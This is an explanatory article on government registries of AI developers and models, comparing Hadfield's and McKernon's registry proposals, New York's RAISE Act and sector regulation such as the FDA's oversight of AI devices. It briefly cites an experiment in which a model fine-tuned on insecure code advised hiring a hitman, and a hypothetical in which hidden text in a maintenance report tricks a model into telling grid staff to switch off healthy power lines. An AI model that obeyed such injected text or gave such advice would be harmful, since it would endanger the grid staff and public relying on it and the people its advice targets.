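# Government registries of AI developers and models, and how they share the work with sector regulators

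## What an AI registry is, and what sector regulators already see

A government registry of artificial intelligence (AI) is an office, with a database, that keeps an official record of who builds certain AI models and usually of the models as well. The law obliges developers to supply the entries. They need no permission to carry on working, but they must make themselves known to the state, and they usually face penalties for staying silent or filing something false. China announced a registry in 2021, the European Union wrote one into its AI Act, and New York State opened one for the largest developers in November 2026. (Software engineers also use "model registry" for a company's private catalogue of its own models, which is a different thing.)

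*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a formal requirement to make a person, company, property or good known to a government agency before it can legally take part in the life of a jurisdiction. Hadfield, a legal scholar, traces the practice to early tax collectors, who needed maps that linked each plot of land to a taxpayer, and to the Qin dynasty in China, which imposed surnames on its population from the fourth century BCE. Hadfield uses the political scientist James Scott's term *legibility* for how far such records let the state identify and understand what it may need to govern.

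### Registration, licensing and similar duties

Company registration is the simplest everyday example. The founders file a name, an address and the name of someone who will accept court papers, and no official judges whether the business is a good idea. Anyone with a grievance can then find out whom to sue.

People often confuse this duty with four similar legal duties. *Notification* is a duty to tell an agency about an event when it happens, as a drug maker does when a patient reacts badly to a medicine. *Public disclosure* makes information available to everyone, as the nutrition panel on a cereal box does, and may not involve a government file. *Licensing* requires a government body's approval before an activity begins, so a hospital must hold a licence before it admits patients. *Product approval* requires the same for a product, so a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator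 has accepted the evidence from clinical trials.

Much of the argument over AI depends on the difference between registration and licensing. Licensing schemes "determine who can engage in certain activities in the first place" (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, *AI Model Registries*, 2024). A registration office needs a form and someone competent to read it. A licensing office also needs a standard for approving or refusing applications, and applicants have to wait for a decision. One law can include both. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a firm must register any substance it makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year, while substances of high concern need authorisation.

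Some registries require much more of registrants than others. A US food facility gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its name, address, food categories and contact details. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens under the Federal Select Agent Program must also describe its security measures and accept inspections, and the government runs background checks on its key staff.

A statute's wording is a poor guide to which kind of duty it imposes. US law uses the term "registering" for pesticides, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's risks before it agrees, so the procedure is an approval. The useful test is whether the activity has to wait for an official decision. Even this distinction is less clear if the state can suspend a registration and forbid customers to buy from anyone unregistered, because the office can then stop a model later, though it cannot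 block it at the start. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and counts it among the advantages of registration.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act combines several of these duties. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the Act on registration, forbids the largest developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This differs from a licence because the section gives the office no power to refuse a statement on the grounds that it thinks the model unsafe. The statement covers the developer's business names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. The Act's notification duty requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General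 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Its public disclosure duty requires large developers to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks.

### Who and what these laws cover

A *developer* is the organisation that trains a model and makes it available. A *deployer* uses the model in its own product or work. A *general-purpose model* can handle many unrelated kinds of task. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that ranks among the most capable of its time.

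"Among the most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers often use *training compute* instead, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, often written as FLOP. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 20,000 such chips working together would need about two months.

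A *sector regulator* is an agency that oversees one field, such as medicines, banking, aviation or energy, while a *central AI authority* is responsible for AI in all fields. New York's arrangement is a hybrid. The office that receives the filings is part of the Department of Financial Services, and the law firm Alston & Bird points out that the department now oversees large AI developers well beyond finance.

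### One model, three customers

Suppose a developer sells one general-purpose model to a hospital, a bank and an electricity grid operator. The hospital uses it to summarise patient records, the bank to sort loan applications, and the grid operator to forecast demand and advise control-room staff. All three are deployers, and each already answers to a sector regulator.

The medical regulator may already have a good deal of information about the hospital's tool. If the tool counts as a medical device in the United States, its manufacturer registers with the FDA and lists the device. McKernon and colleagues describe two other FDA systems that would apply. One is a database of device identifiers, which records the product's name, model and version. The other is a collection of adverse-event reports, which records what went wrong and what happened to the patient. If hospital staff paste notes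 into an ordinary chatbot instead, that use may not appear in any of these records.

A bank supervisor learns about an AI tool through the bank that uses it. The supervisor can read the loan files, check for signs of unlawful discrimination among rejected applicants, and ask how the bank tested the tool before relying on it. An energy regulator can similarly ask a grid operator about its operating procedures, outages and control room security.

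These inquiries reveal little about the underlying model. The developer knows what data it used for training, what its own tests found, who else has bought the model and which faults it has already found, but it may publish only some of this. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, complained that what policymakers knew about generative models was "entirely a function of what the relevant companies have chosen to disclose". California and New York have since required large developers to publish some information, but neither state requires a developer to give the FDA or a bank supervisor the full record.

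A regulator also cannot get all the missing information by testing the model from outside. For example, an auditor can test whether a chatbot encourages users to harm themselves by sending it trial prompts and reading the replies. But as Hadfield explains, the auditor cannot tell from this how often real users send such prompts, what filters or later training shaped the replies, or whether the developer has changed the model since the test.

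If the model sometimes ignores the last pages of a very long document, the hospital's summary might omit an allergy, the bank's loan file might lose a page of debts, and the grid operator's maintenance report might lose its latest warning. Each regulator may hear of one incident in its own field, but it has no reason to connect it with the other two because it doesn't know that the three organisations bought the same model. A regulator whose powers extend to a firm's suppliers can ask the developer more questions, but only on behalf of its own field.

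Creating a registry is not enough to fill this gap. New York's list of required contents includes nothing about training data, test results, customers or known faults, although the law lets the office ask for more.

### Why the gap used to be small

Until about 2022, most commercial AI systems did one job. A team collected labelled examples, such as scans that doctors had marked as malignant or benign, and trained a system to tell them apart. Banks used similar systems to separate loan applicants likely to repay from those likely to default. Hadfield calls these uses "highly legible to the state", because an identifiable business had put each one into an identifiable product or process. A medical regulator that examined a tumour detector was examining the product and the model together, so there was little else it needed to see. How a bank's system behaved had no bearing on the hospital's.

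ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made a different arrangement familiar, in which one company trains a model and thousands of others build on it. Hadfield compares such models to electricity, which governments regulate along with the appliances that run on it. The comparison is suggestive, but being general-purpose is not enough to justify a registry. Hospitals and banks also depend on spreadsheets, which are general-purpose too, and hardly anyone proposes registering them.

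Hadfield's stronger argument is that people outside the developer can work out very little about a model. Engineers can trace a failure in conventional software to code that a person wrote, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large model. Changing a model for one purpose can also change its behavior in unrelated areas. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers further trained a publicly available model on examples of insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also produced advice to hire a hitman when a user was unhappy with their spouse. A bank supervisor who looks only at lending has no way to anticipate such effects.

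Secrecy makes this worse. A regulator or a university can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against public science, and inventors must explain how their inventions work to get a patent. But the leading AI companies protect their methods as trade secrets, and training a comparable model to study costs at least tens of millions of dollars, more than most academic researchers can afford.

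### A short timeline

- **November 2019:** The City of New York's *Executive Order No. 50* (2019) created an officer to whom city agencies had to report the algorithmic tools they used in decisions; *Executive Order 3* (2022) later abolished the post.
- **2021:** China's Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions required providers of algorithms that could sway or mobilise the public to file basic details and a self-assessment within 10 days of release, and later rules extended the filing to generative AI.
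- **July 2023:** Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models in the United States.
- **October 2023:** President Biden's executive order required developers to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a line that no existing model had crossed, according to the research group Convergence Analysis.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act entered into force, with a database for "high-risk" systems in fields such as critical infrastructure, education and law enforcement.
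- **January 2025:** President Trump repealed the Biden order.
- **September 2025:** California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which relies on publication and incident reports and creates no registry.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act, whose final version, signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

McKernon and colleagues count the New York City order as the first significant model registry. That is generous, because the order applied only to the city's own agencies and private developers had to file nothing. The later schemes also differ in how they determine what is covered. Coverage depends on influence over public opinion in China's scheme, the use of a system in the EU database, computing power in the Biden order, and the company in New York State's filing.

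### Three positions and five questions

Supporters of registering first, including Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, want the state to collect information before it writes new rules for AI, and they expect sector regulators to write many of those rules. Some opponents would leave AI to the sector regulators because they think harm arises where people use a model, and existing agencies already police those uses. Others think a registry is too weak a response to the most capable models and want a central authority that can test such models and refuse them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published in the same month as the registry proposal, made an early case for government oversight of frontier development on grounds of public safety.

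These camps disagree on five questions. The first is what to register. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a debate between regulating models and regulating their uses, and reject both in favour of regulating the large companies that build the models. The second question is whether working registries give governments useful information, and the third is how a central registry and the sector regulators could divide the work. The fourth is whether other agencies will turn registered information into rules, which the case for registering first depends on. The fifth is what registration costs and how much of it the law allows.

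## The case for registering first and regulating later

Three publications make the case for starting with a registry. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly set it out in a short commentary in July 2023. At the time, Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy for five years, Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and O'Reilly ran a technology publisher. McKernon and colleagues turned the commentary into a detailed design in 2024. Hadfield defended the idea again in a 2026 *PNAS* article, as part of a larger argument that AI law needs working institutions before detailed rules.

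### The argument

Export controls and bans on biological weapons already cover some of the worst things people might do with a large model, but an agency cannot enforce them against a developer it does not know about. A registry would help agencies enforce these laws even if no new AI law followed.

Developers hold most of the missing facts, but no single company has all of them. Hadfield and colleagues point out that each developer can only guess at what its rivals have built. An office that received filings from every developer would therefore have more information than any of them. If one developer reported that its model could find security holes in hospital software, the office could ask the others whether they had tested for the same ability. Hadfield and colleagues also argue on democratic grounds that company executives, who owe legal duties to their shareholders, should not be the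 only people who decide how fast these models spread or what tests must come first.

The next step in Hadfield's argument, and politically the most persuasive, is that governments can register models while experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio think AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun thinks this is ridiculous. A government would have to take a side to ban or license a model, but not to find out what the model is. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about police use of facial recognition. A ban needs broad agreement that the harms outweigh the benefits, whereas a duty to disclose needs agreement only that the public has an interest in knowing.

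Hadfield goes further and says governments need registration to resolve the debate about risk. That seems too strong. Hinton and LeCun disagree mostly about systems nobody has built yet, and filings on existing models will not settle that disagreement. They could settle narrower questions, such as whether several developers have independently found the same dangerous ability.

Running a registry would also help the government build expertise in AI. Hadfield hopes the registry will be the "seed crystal for any regulatory agencies that evidence suggests should be created". McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run the registry itself for this reason, with very little outsourcing. They point to credit-rating firms, whose judgments regulators relied on before the 2008 financial crisis, and to Boeing, which certified parts of its own aircraft for the aviation regulator. Contractors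 might do the work faster, but the expertise would stay with them.

Specific rules come last, and many would come from other agencies. Suppose registry staff notice that three developers have reported that their models have trouble with very long documents. The staff could tell the energy regulator, which could then require grid operators to split long maintenance reports before a model reads them. Neither agency would need the other's expertise in grids or model training. This part of the argument is a prediction about how agencies would behave.

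### Which models would register

Hadfield and colleagues wanted to set the initial threshold slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. McKernon and colleagues replaced this with four tests, and a model that met any one of them would have to register:

- Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
- Its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about six times the largest amount then on record.
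- It uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time while running. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and people often call them *weights*.
- Its training used at least 10^23 operations, and either the data came mainly from a high-risk field or the model has shown that it makes dangerous work in that field easier.

The high-risk fields cover nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy or improve itself. The numbers were chosen to leave out every model deployed before January 2024.

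On Hadfield's account, these thresholds mark the limit of what officials know about models, not the point where models become dangerous. Officials have some idea of what existing models do, but they don't know what the next generation will do. McKernon and colleagues separate the thresholds from risk less strictly. They want to capture models that pose a potential risk of significant harm, and their fourth test is clearly about risk.

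A compute threshold should rise as officials learn about each generation of models if it marks the limit of the state's knowledge, but fall if it marks danger. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with between a sixth and an eighth of the compute. An office that kept raising its threshold would miss small models that can do what large ones used to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by regulating large developers instead of models.

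Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public. Other registries require earlier filing. The FDA, for instance, requires drug companies to register a new drug before clinical trials begin. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could do harm while its developer is still testing it, or if someone stole it. They chose the later date because early filings would be less reliable and would cover many models that never reach the public. As a result, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months without telling the registry.

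### What a developer would file

McKernon and colleagues tried to keep the filing short and to limit it mostly to things a developer already knows.

| Subject | What the developer files | What it need not file |
|---|---|---|
| Company and model | Legal name, address, emergency contact, and the name and market status of each version | Client lists, revenue and staff numbers, which are optional extras |
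| Size and compute | Number of parameters and total training compute, each accurate to within 10% | The weights themselves |
| Training data | Amount, accurate to within 5%, and type (text, images, genetic data and so on) | Where the data came from, or its copyright status |
| Design | General type, number and kinds of layers, and any major innovation | Enough detail for a rival to copy it |
| Tests | Methods and results of any tests the developer ran | Results of any particular test |
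| Use and openness | Purpose in plain language, other major uses found, and whether outsiders can obtain the weights, data or code | A complete list of possible uses |
| Monitoring | What the developer watches after release, and what triggers a response | Live access for the government |

The filing would also describe the hardware and the security measures that protect the model. Hadfield's list is shorter but includes the sources of the training data. McKernon and colleagues left these out because developers guard them closely and would probably oppose the whole registry to protect them.

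Under the row on tests, a developer that had checked how its model handles long documents and found that it ignores the last pages would have to report the fault, while a developer that had never checked would have nothing to report. If a bad result might bring official scrutiny, a cautious lawyer could advise the company to test less. The paper does not call for particular tests to be required, on the grounds that the available ones are not good enough. That was a fair judgment in 2024, but it leaves careful developers more exposed than careless ones.

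### Keeping the record current

Developers change their models constantly. GPT-3 was a group of eight models when OpenAI announced it in 2020, and the group later grew to more than fifty. Requiring a new filing for each version would overwhelm the registry with filings, so McKernon and colleagues borrow an idea from drug regulation. The FDA lets a company register medicines together if they contain the same active ingredient and differ only in strength. Similarly, a developer could register a *model family* and file full details only for its most capable members.

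A new version would need a full submission if its size, compute, training data or a measured dangerous ability exceeded the family's previous best by a suggested 20%. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name. Any model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family. Every member of a family would be subject to whatever rules applied to the strongest one, to discourage developers from putting everything into one family.

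The 20% rule would catch a much larger model but might miss a small change with large effects. In the experiment where training on insecure code led a model to recommend hiring a hitman, the extra training was very small compared with the original run. Under the rule, the developer of such a version would probably have filed only a new name, unless its own tests had detected the change in behavior.

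Developers would also review every entry twice a year and confirm or correct it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, had proposed quarterly reports in September 2024. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reporting would put constant pressure on developers and reveal little more, while a yearly review would leave entries out of date.

### Secrecy, penalties and the office itself

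Only approved officials would see the filings. The public could search for a model and learn only whether its developer had registered it. McKernon and colleagues give good reasons for this. Test results might help criminals misuse a model, and details of its design might help competitors or encourage a race. They also count less public scrutiny as a practical advantage of private registries. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint that a few executives make these decisions in private, since a confidential registry extends access to the facts only to officials.

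Developers that failed to register properly would pay a percentage of their annual turnover or a daily fine. A fixed sum that would ruin a university group would mean little to a large company. Hadfield and colleagues mention the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. They add that a developer that files deceptive information should at least lose its registration.

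They suggested initially placing the registry in the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, Hadfield left open whether the Canadian office should answer to Parliament instead.

### How buyer verification would work for a grid operator

The proposals would enforce registration more through customers than through fines. Under *buyer verification*, commercial customers would have to check that a model is registered before using it. McKernon and colleagues compare this to American employers' duty to check that new workers may legally work in the country, and to banks' duty to check who their customers are. Thousands of buyers would then do checks that a small government office could not, and foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to register too.

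Before a grid operator signs a contract for a model that will provide forecasting and control-room advice, its purchasing team looks up the model's identifier on the public portal. The team also asks the developer to promise in the contract that the registration is valid. If the team skips the check and the model is unregistered, the operator pays a fine in proportion to the operator's size. If the operator instead buys a tool that a software firm has built on the model, the firm has the same duty to check.

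Now suppose another developer reports that hidden text in a maintenance report can trick its model into telling staff to switch off healthy power lines. Registry officials ask the operator's supplier to run the same test. The supplier's model also fails, so they suspend its registration. Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might check a model's status with every request. If the operator's software did this, the operator would lose the tool within seconds.

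Suspending the model would probably be a nuisance for forecasting, because the operator can go back to its older software. It could be dangerous in the control room if staff have come to depend on the model and the suspension arrives during a storm. When a fault matters in only one use, suspending the whole model is too broad a response. Registry officials may know a great deal about the model but nothing about the state of the grid that evening. The energy regulator can better judge whether the operator needs a day's notice, or whether forecasting could continue while the control-room use stops.

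A suspension also fails to reach some copies of a model. If the developer has published the weights, an operator can run the model on its own computers without sending requests through the developer, so the suspension would depend on the operator obeying it. Hadfield leaves open whether buyers should have to check registration for this kind of internal use.

### Would evaders stand out?

Hadfield and colleagues say that registration would help separate scrupulous developers from troubling ones, because companies that evade such an easy requirement would show that they deserve a closer look. This works only if someone already knows about the unregistered model from another source, since the registry lists only developers that complied.

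If the grid operator searches the portal for a model and finds nothing, the developer may have broken the law, or the model may fall below the threshold. The operator cannot measure training compute from outside, so it has to take the seller's word for it, and a dishonest developer could understate the figure.

Buyer verification exposes a company that sells a well-known model openly and ignores the rule, because customers, rivals and journalists would notice. A group that trains a model in secret for its own use, or sells it to criminals, has no customers who would check. The state would need other evidence to find it, such as records from companies that rent out computing power or a tip from an employee.

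A registration requirement would still help after investigators have found someone who evaded it. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people working for foreign governments and other foreign principals to register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to the work, and Guha and colleagues note that a wilful violation can bring a prison sentence. The register does not expose secret agents, but once investigators have found one, failure to register is an offence they can often prove more easily than the underlying harm. An AI registry could give prosecutors the same option.

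Filings that look honest can also be inaccurate. Guha and colleagues, including Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, warn that agencies need auditors or inside informants to find false statements and omissions. The 10% and 5% margins in the 2024 design are useful only if someone can check the numbers independently.

### Is a registry that can suspend a model still only a registry?

American food law is a useful comparison. Food companies must renew their registrations every two years, but they need no approval to open. In January 2011 Congress gave the FDA the power to suspend a registration. The agency first used it on 26 November 2012 against Sunland, a peanut processor at the centre of a recall over possible *Salmonella*. Sunland could not sell food from the plant anywhere in the country until the agency lifted the order (Carvajal and Fleder, 2012, *In a FSMA First, FDA Suspends a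 Food Facility's Registration*). The FDA said this was the first time it could in effect stop a company's distribution on its own.

The law still counts as registration, because thousands of food companies open without waiting for approval. The FDA has also rarely used its power to suspend registrations. Food Logistics' *FDA Has Suspended 6 Facility Registrations Under FSMA* reported six suspensions in nearly seven years. One reason may be that, under the U.S. Code's *Registration of food facilities*, nobody below the FDA's commissioner can order one.

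This power is more serious in the AI case for two reasons. First, shoppers can buy other peanut butter when one plant closes, but suspending a leading model could halt work at thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities at once, so the mere threat would give officials great influence over a developer. Second, the grounds for suspension are less clear. Scientists can identify *Salmonella* in a jar and agree that nobody should eat it, whereas Hadfield would allow a suspension when officials detect "significant enough risks", a standard that somebody has to interpret.

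The proposal rejects mandatory standards for now because nobody knows enough to write good ones. But an official who suspends a model for being too dangerous is applying a safety standard, even if nobody has written it down. A developer could therefore operate only as long as the office allowed it. The arguments for collecting information do not cover the power to suspend models, which needs its own justification, including a stated trigger and a route of appeal.

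A registry can come to work like a licensing scheme even without any suspension power. Guha and colleagues point out that disclosure costs can be high enough to limit who can develop AI, which makes the duty to disclose work like a licence or a ban. In a policy brief on the same research, Stanford HAI adds that many objections to licensing also apply to registration. The short form that McKernon and colleagues propose is a sensible protection against this, provided later officials keep it short.

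### Is it a first step to heavier regulation?

McKernon and colleagues deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Immediately afterwards, they list measures it could make possible, including licences, compulsory outside testing, limits on who may use the most powerful models, and audits of developers. Hadfield and colleagues are more direct, calling registration a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need for it, such as for models that manage the power grid.

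Critics can point to China's algorithm registry. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that it began as a light duty to file after release and became a licence. From 2023, companies had to pass a security assessment and register before offering generative AI to the public. Regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its loyalty to "core socialist values". Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, was arguing against a White House plan to review models before release, not the Hadfield proposal, but the same worry applies to both.

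China is evidence that officials can turn a registry into a licensing system largely by changing how they handle applications. It is weaker evidence that this would happen elsewhere, because the Chinese government built its registry to manage public opinion. In the American food case, the FDA could not suspend any registrant until Congress passed a new law. American politics has also pushed against mandatory licensing. According to the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 invited developers to share models with federal evaluators voluntarily and specified that it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

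The critics are right that registration makes heavier regulation easier, which is much of its purpose. Proponents promise that evidence will come before the heavier rules. A legislature can make that promise more credible by requiring the office, in the statute, to accept every complete filing. Moving to licensing would then require a new vote, which a later legislature would still be free to hold.

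### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reaches a similar position through a different argument. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argue that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that how it would do so is highly uncertain. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost any amount of money on preparing to write good ones. Hiring experts, setting up secure ways to share information and drafting flexible powers all take years, so they argue that a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start too late.

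Hadfield argues that governments should gather information before they write rules. Winter and Bullock add a reason for urgency, explaining why governments cannot wait to gather it until people agree that rules are necessary. They also want agencies to share what they learn, especially in countries that leave AI to sector regulators, because officials cannot set up channels for sharing it in the middle of an emergency.

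Winter and Bullock disagree with McKernon and colleagues about what counts as a burden. Winter and Bullock describe the quarterly reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security as roughly five companies sending one email every few months, while McKernon and colleagues thought the same reports too frequent. Assembling the test results for each report takes more work than sending the email. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the rule's basic idea but asked for changes to how often they would report.

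Winter and Bullock's package also addresses some of the weaknesses of a registry on its own. They would add legal protection for employees who report dangers, which could reveal what a developer left out of its filing, and later independent audits to check what companies say. They consider recruitment the most important task and do not expect expertise to come from processing forms. They note that Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much money as its American counterpart.

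The proposals differ most sharply on emergency powers. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out any large expansion of them, because a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies by using them against a domestic company. Hadfield's off-switch is narrower than the powers they have in mind, but it raises the same worry, since an official who can halt a model for safety reasons might also halt it for political ones. Bullock (2026) concedes that even without such a switch, nobody can promise that governments will never abuse new authority over AI.

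They favour "if-then" rules, which lawmakers write in advance and which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Such rules could make the suspension power easier to defend. A statute could withhold this power until, say, two independent laboratories had shown that a model gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Developers would know beforehand what could make them lose their registration, and officials could not invent the reason afterwards. But lawmakers would have to choose the event now, with the same limited knowledge that makes a registry attractive.

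## The case for leaving AI to sector regulators

The most fully developed alternative to a registry comes from Britain, where the government decided in 2023 that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a policy paper from what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to challenge a decision. Regulators would apply them using their existing powers, with no new AI regulator and, at first, no new AI law. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the plan, according to the government's response to its consultation, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024).

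A Conservative government wrote that plan, but Labour ministers have kept its central idea. A written answer (UK Parliament, 2025) called for expert regulators to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated this for the "vast majority" of systems. Singapore's digital ministry takes a similar view, that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures already deal with that harm (MDDI, 2026).

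### Why the use matters more than the model

DSIT compares a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop with a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. If the first misinterprets a message, someone gets the wrong shirt, but the same mistake by the second could send a seriously ill person home. Both might run on the same model, in which case a registry would hold the same entry for each.

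DSIT considers even a single sector too broad a category for judging the risk of AI. For example, software that checks power station machinery for superficial scratches is part of critical infrastructure but not very dangerous.

Two American computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, go further and argue that safety is not a property of a model. Someone who asks a model for a polite email from a bank may work for the bank or may be planning a fraud, and the text could be identical. The email becomes fraudulent because of the link the sender adds and the people it is sent to, and the model has no information about either. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related argument in 2024 when he vetoed a California bill on large models, objecting that it did not consider whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting.

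*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a neutral primer for American lawmakers, offers a more general reason. Rules become less precise the further they apply from the person who might be harmed. A limit on what a model can do affects every customer, so making the model less useful to attackers may also make it less useful to defenders.

Regulators told DSIT that a risk assessment should also count what is lost when AI isn't used. A medical regulator can compare the errors of a scan-reading tool with the harm patients suffer while they wait for a radiologist. An office that knows only the model's size and test scores can't make that comparison.

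These are good arguments against banning a model or setting one safety standard for all its uses. They are weaker against a registry, which only collects information. Someone who believes that harm depends on the use may still want to know which model a hospital is using. The arguments also depend on somebody overseeing the use, and no sector regulator will inspect the work of a criminal who asks a model for help with a pathogen.

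### What existing regulators know and can do

The acceptable error rate differs by field. Doctors already miss some tumours, and a medical regulator has evidence on how many. A grid operator can tolerate a poor demand forecast on a mild afternoon but not during a cold snap. Someone with no background in either field would have to learn this before writing a sensible rule.

The agencies also have existing laws they can apply to AI. DSIT describes a hypothetical insurer that wants to use AI to set premiums. Data protection, equality and consumer law could all apply, along with the Financial Services and Markets Act. The insurer would find it hard to work out what all four require, so DSIT proposes that the regulators concerned write joint guidance. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, argued before a UK parliamentary committee that existing regulation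 applies to large language models even where it was not written with AI in mind, and that existing regulators may be best placed to handle new measures as well.

Supporters of sector regulation would fill specific gaps in the law and leave the rest unchanged. For example, British road safety law relied on licensing human drivers, which does not help when software does the driving. No regulator could fix this with its existing powers, so the government introduced a bill on automated vehicles.

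Other gaps are much larger. A witness told another committee of the UK Parliament that Britain has no regulator for several areas where AI matters a lot, including recruitment and much of the benefits and tax systems. Leaving AI to sector regulators cannot work in those areas. Britain's education regulators have no explicit responsibility for the technology schools use. The witness also said that existing regulators are short of money and powers.

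### Would a central list go out of date?

If developers confirm their entries only twice a year, a registry could list a model for months after customers have stopped using it. A bank supervisor who wants to know which models a bank is using now would do better to ask the bank.

The other complaint is duplication. DSIT expected a new cross-sector AI regulator to "introduce complexity and confusion" and probably to conflict with existing regulators. Businesses had told it that small firms struggle when several agencies make overlapping demands. But DSIT was writing about a regulator with its own rules. An office that only keeps records would have fewer ways to conflict with existing regulators. The registry proposals would also cover only a few very large developers, so the companies most likely to report the same details twice could easily afford to.

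### How the FDA handles AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an example of a sector regulator that already oversees AI. Suppose a company makes software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans so that radiologists look at those scans first. The company states what the software is for and tests it on scans that doctors have already checked for bleeding. It sends the results to the FDA, whose reviewers can ask for more information before they allow the product to be sold. After that, the company has to report serious injuries and malfunctions, and the FDA can inspect its facilities.

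Most companies take the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the "de novo" route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024, 877 had come through 510(k) and 22 through de novo, according to a study reported by RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals.

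All of this is product approval, so leaving AI to sector regulators can mean stricter rules than a registry would bring, at least in fields with a strong regulator.

Software changes more often than an X-ray machine, so the FDA lets a maker submit a plan for future changes along with the product. The maker describes what it expects to change and how it will test each change. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again each time. The 20% rule in the registry proposal is based mostly on the model itself, whereas the FDA's method depends on whether the product still does its particular job, which is closer to what patients care about.

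The agency also keeps a public list to identify authorised devices that use AI and to give developers an idea of what it expects (FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). The list had 1,614 entries when updated on 4 September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology (IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026)). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 6 devices for 2015 and 335 for 2025.

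Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, noted that the FDA did not update the list from September 2024 until July 2025. This did little damage, because every authorisation creates a record in the agency's searchable databases whether or not anyone adds it to the list. The Medical Futurist, an independent website, had even compiled its own database before the FDA published one.

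Opponents of a registry can fairly say that a good sector regulator produces the records a registry would hold as a by-product of its work. Supporters can answer that nothing similar produces records about general-purpose models, so if a central office let its list lapse for ten months, there would be no other database of those models to consult.

The FDA's success also comes mostly from the older, single-purpose kind of AI. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports on a July 2026 study that found growth was concentrated in specialties that rely on images. Sixteen hundred such devices are good evidence that the FDA can regulate narrow AI, but much weaker evidence that it can regulate products built on another company's general-purpose model.

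### What a device maker must disclose about someone else's model

Suppose a company builds a tool that reads a patient's notes and warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using a model rented from a large developer. American law requires the company, as the device's maker, to describe its software and prove that the finished tool works for its stated purpose.

Since 2023, makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a list of their software components, including commercial ones. A model installed in the device would belong on that list. It is less clear how to handle a model that runs on the developer's computers and only sends answers to the device.

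The maker can't file information it doesn't have, and its own sepsis tests won't reveal the training data or a fault that a bank reported last month. The public list helps even less, because its entries give details such as the submission number, device and company, according to an earlier FDA update.

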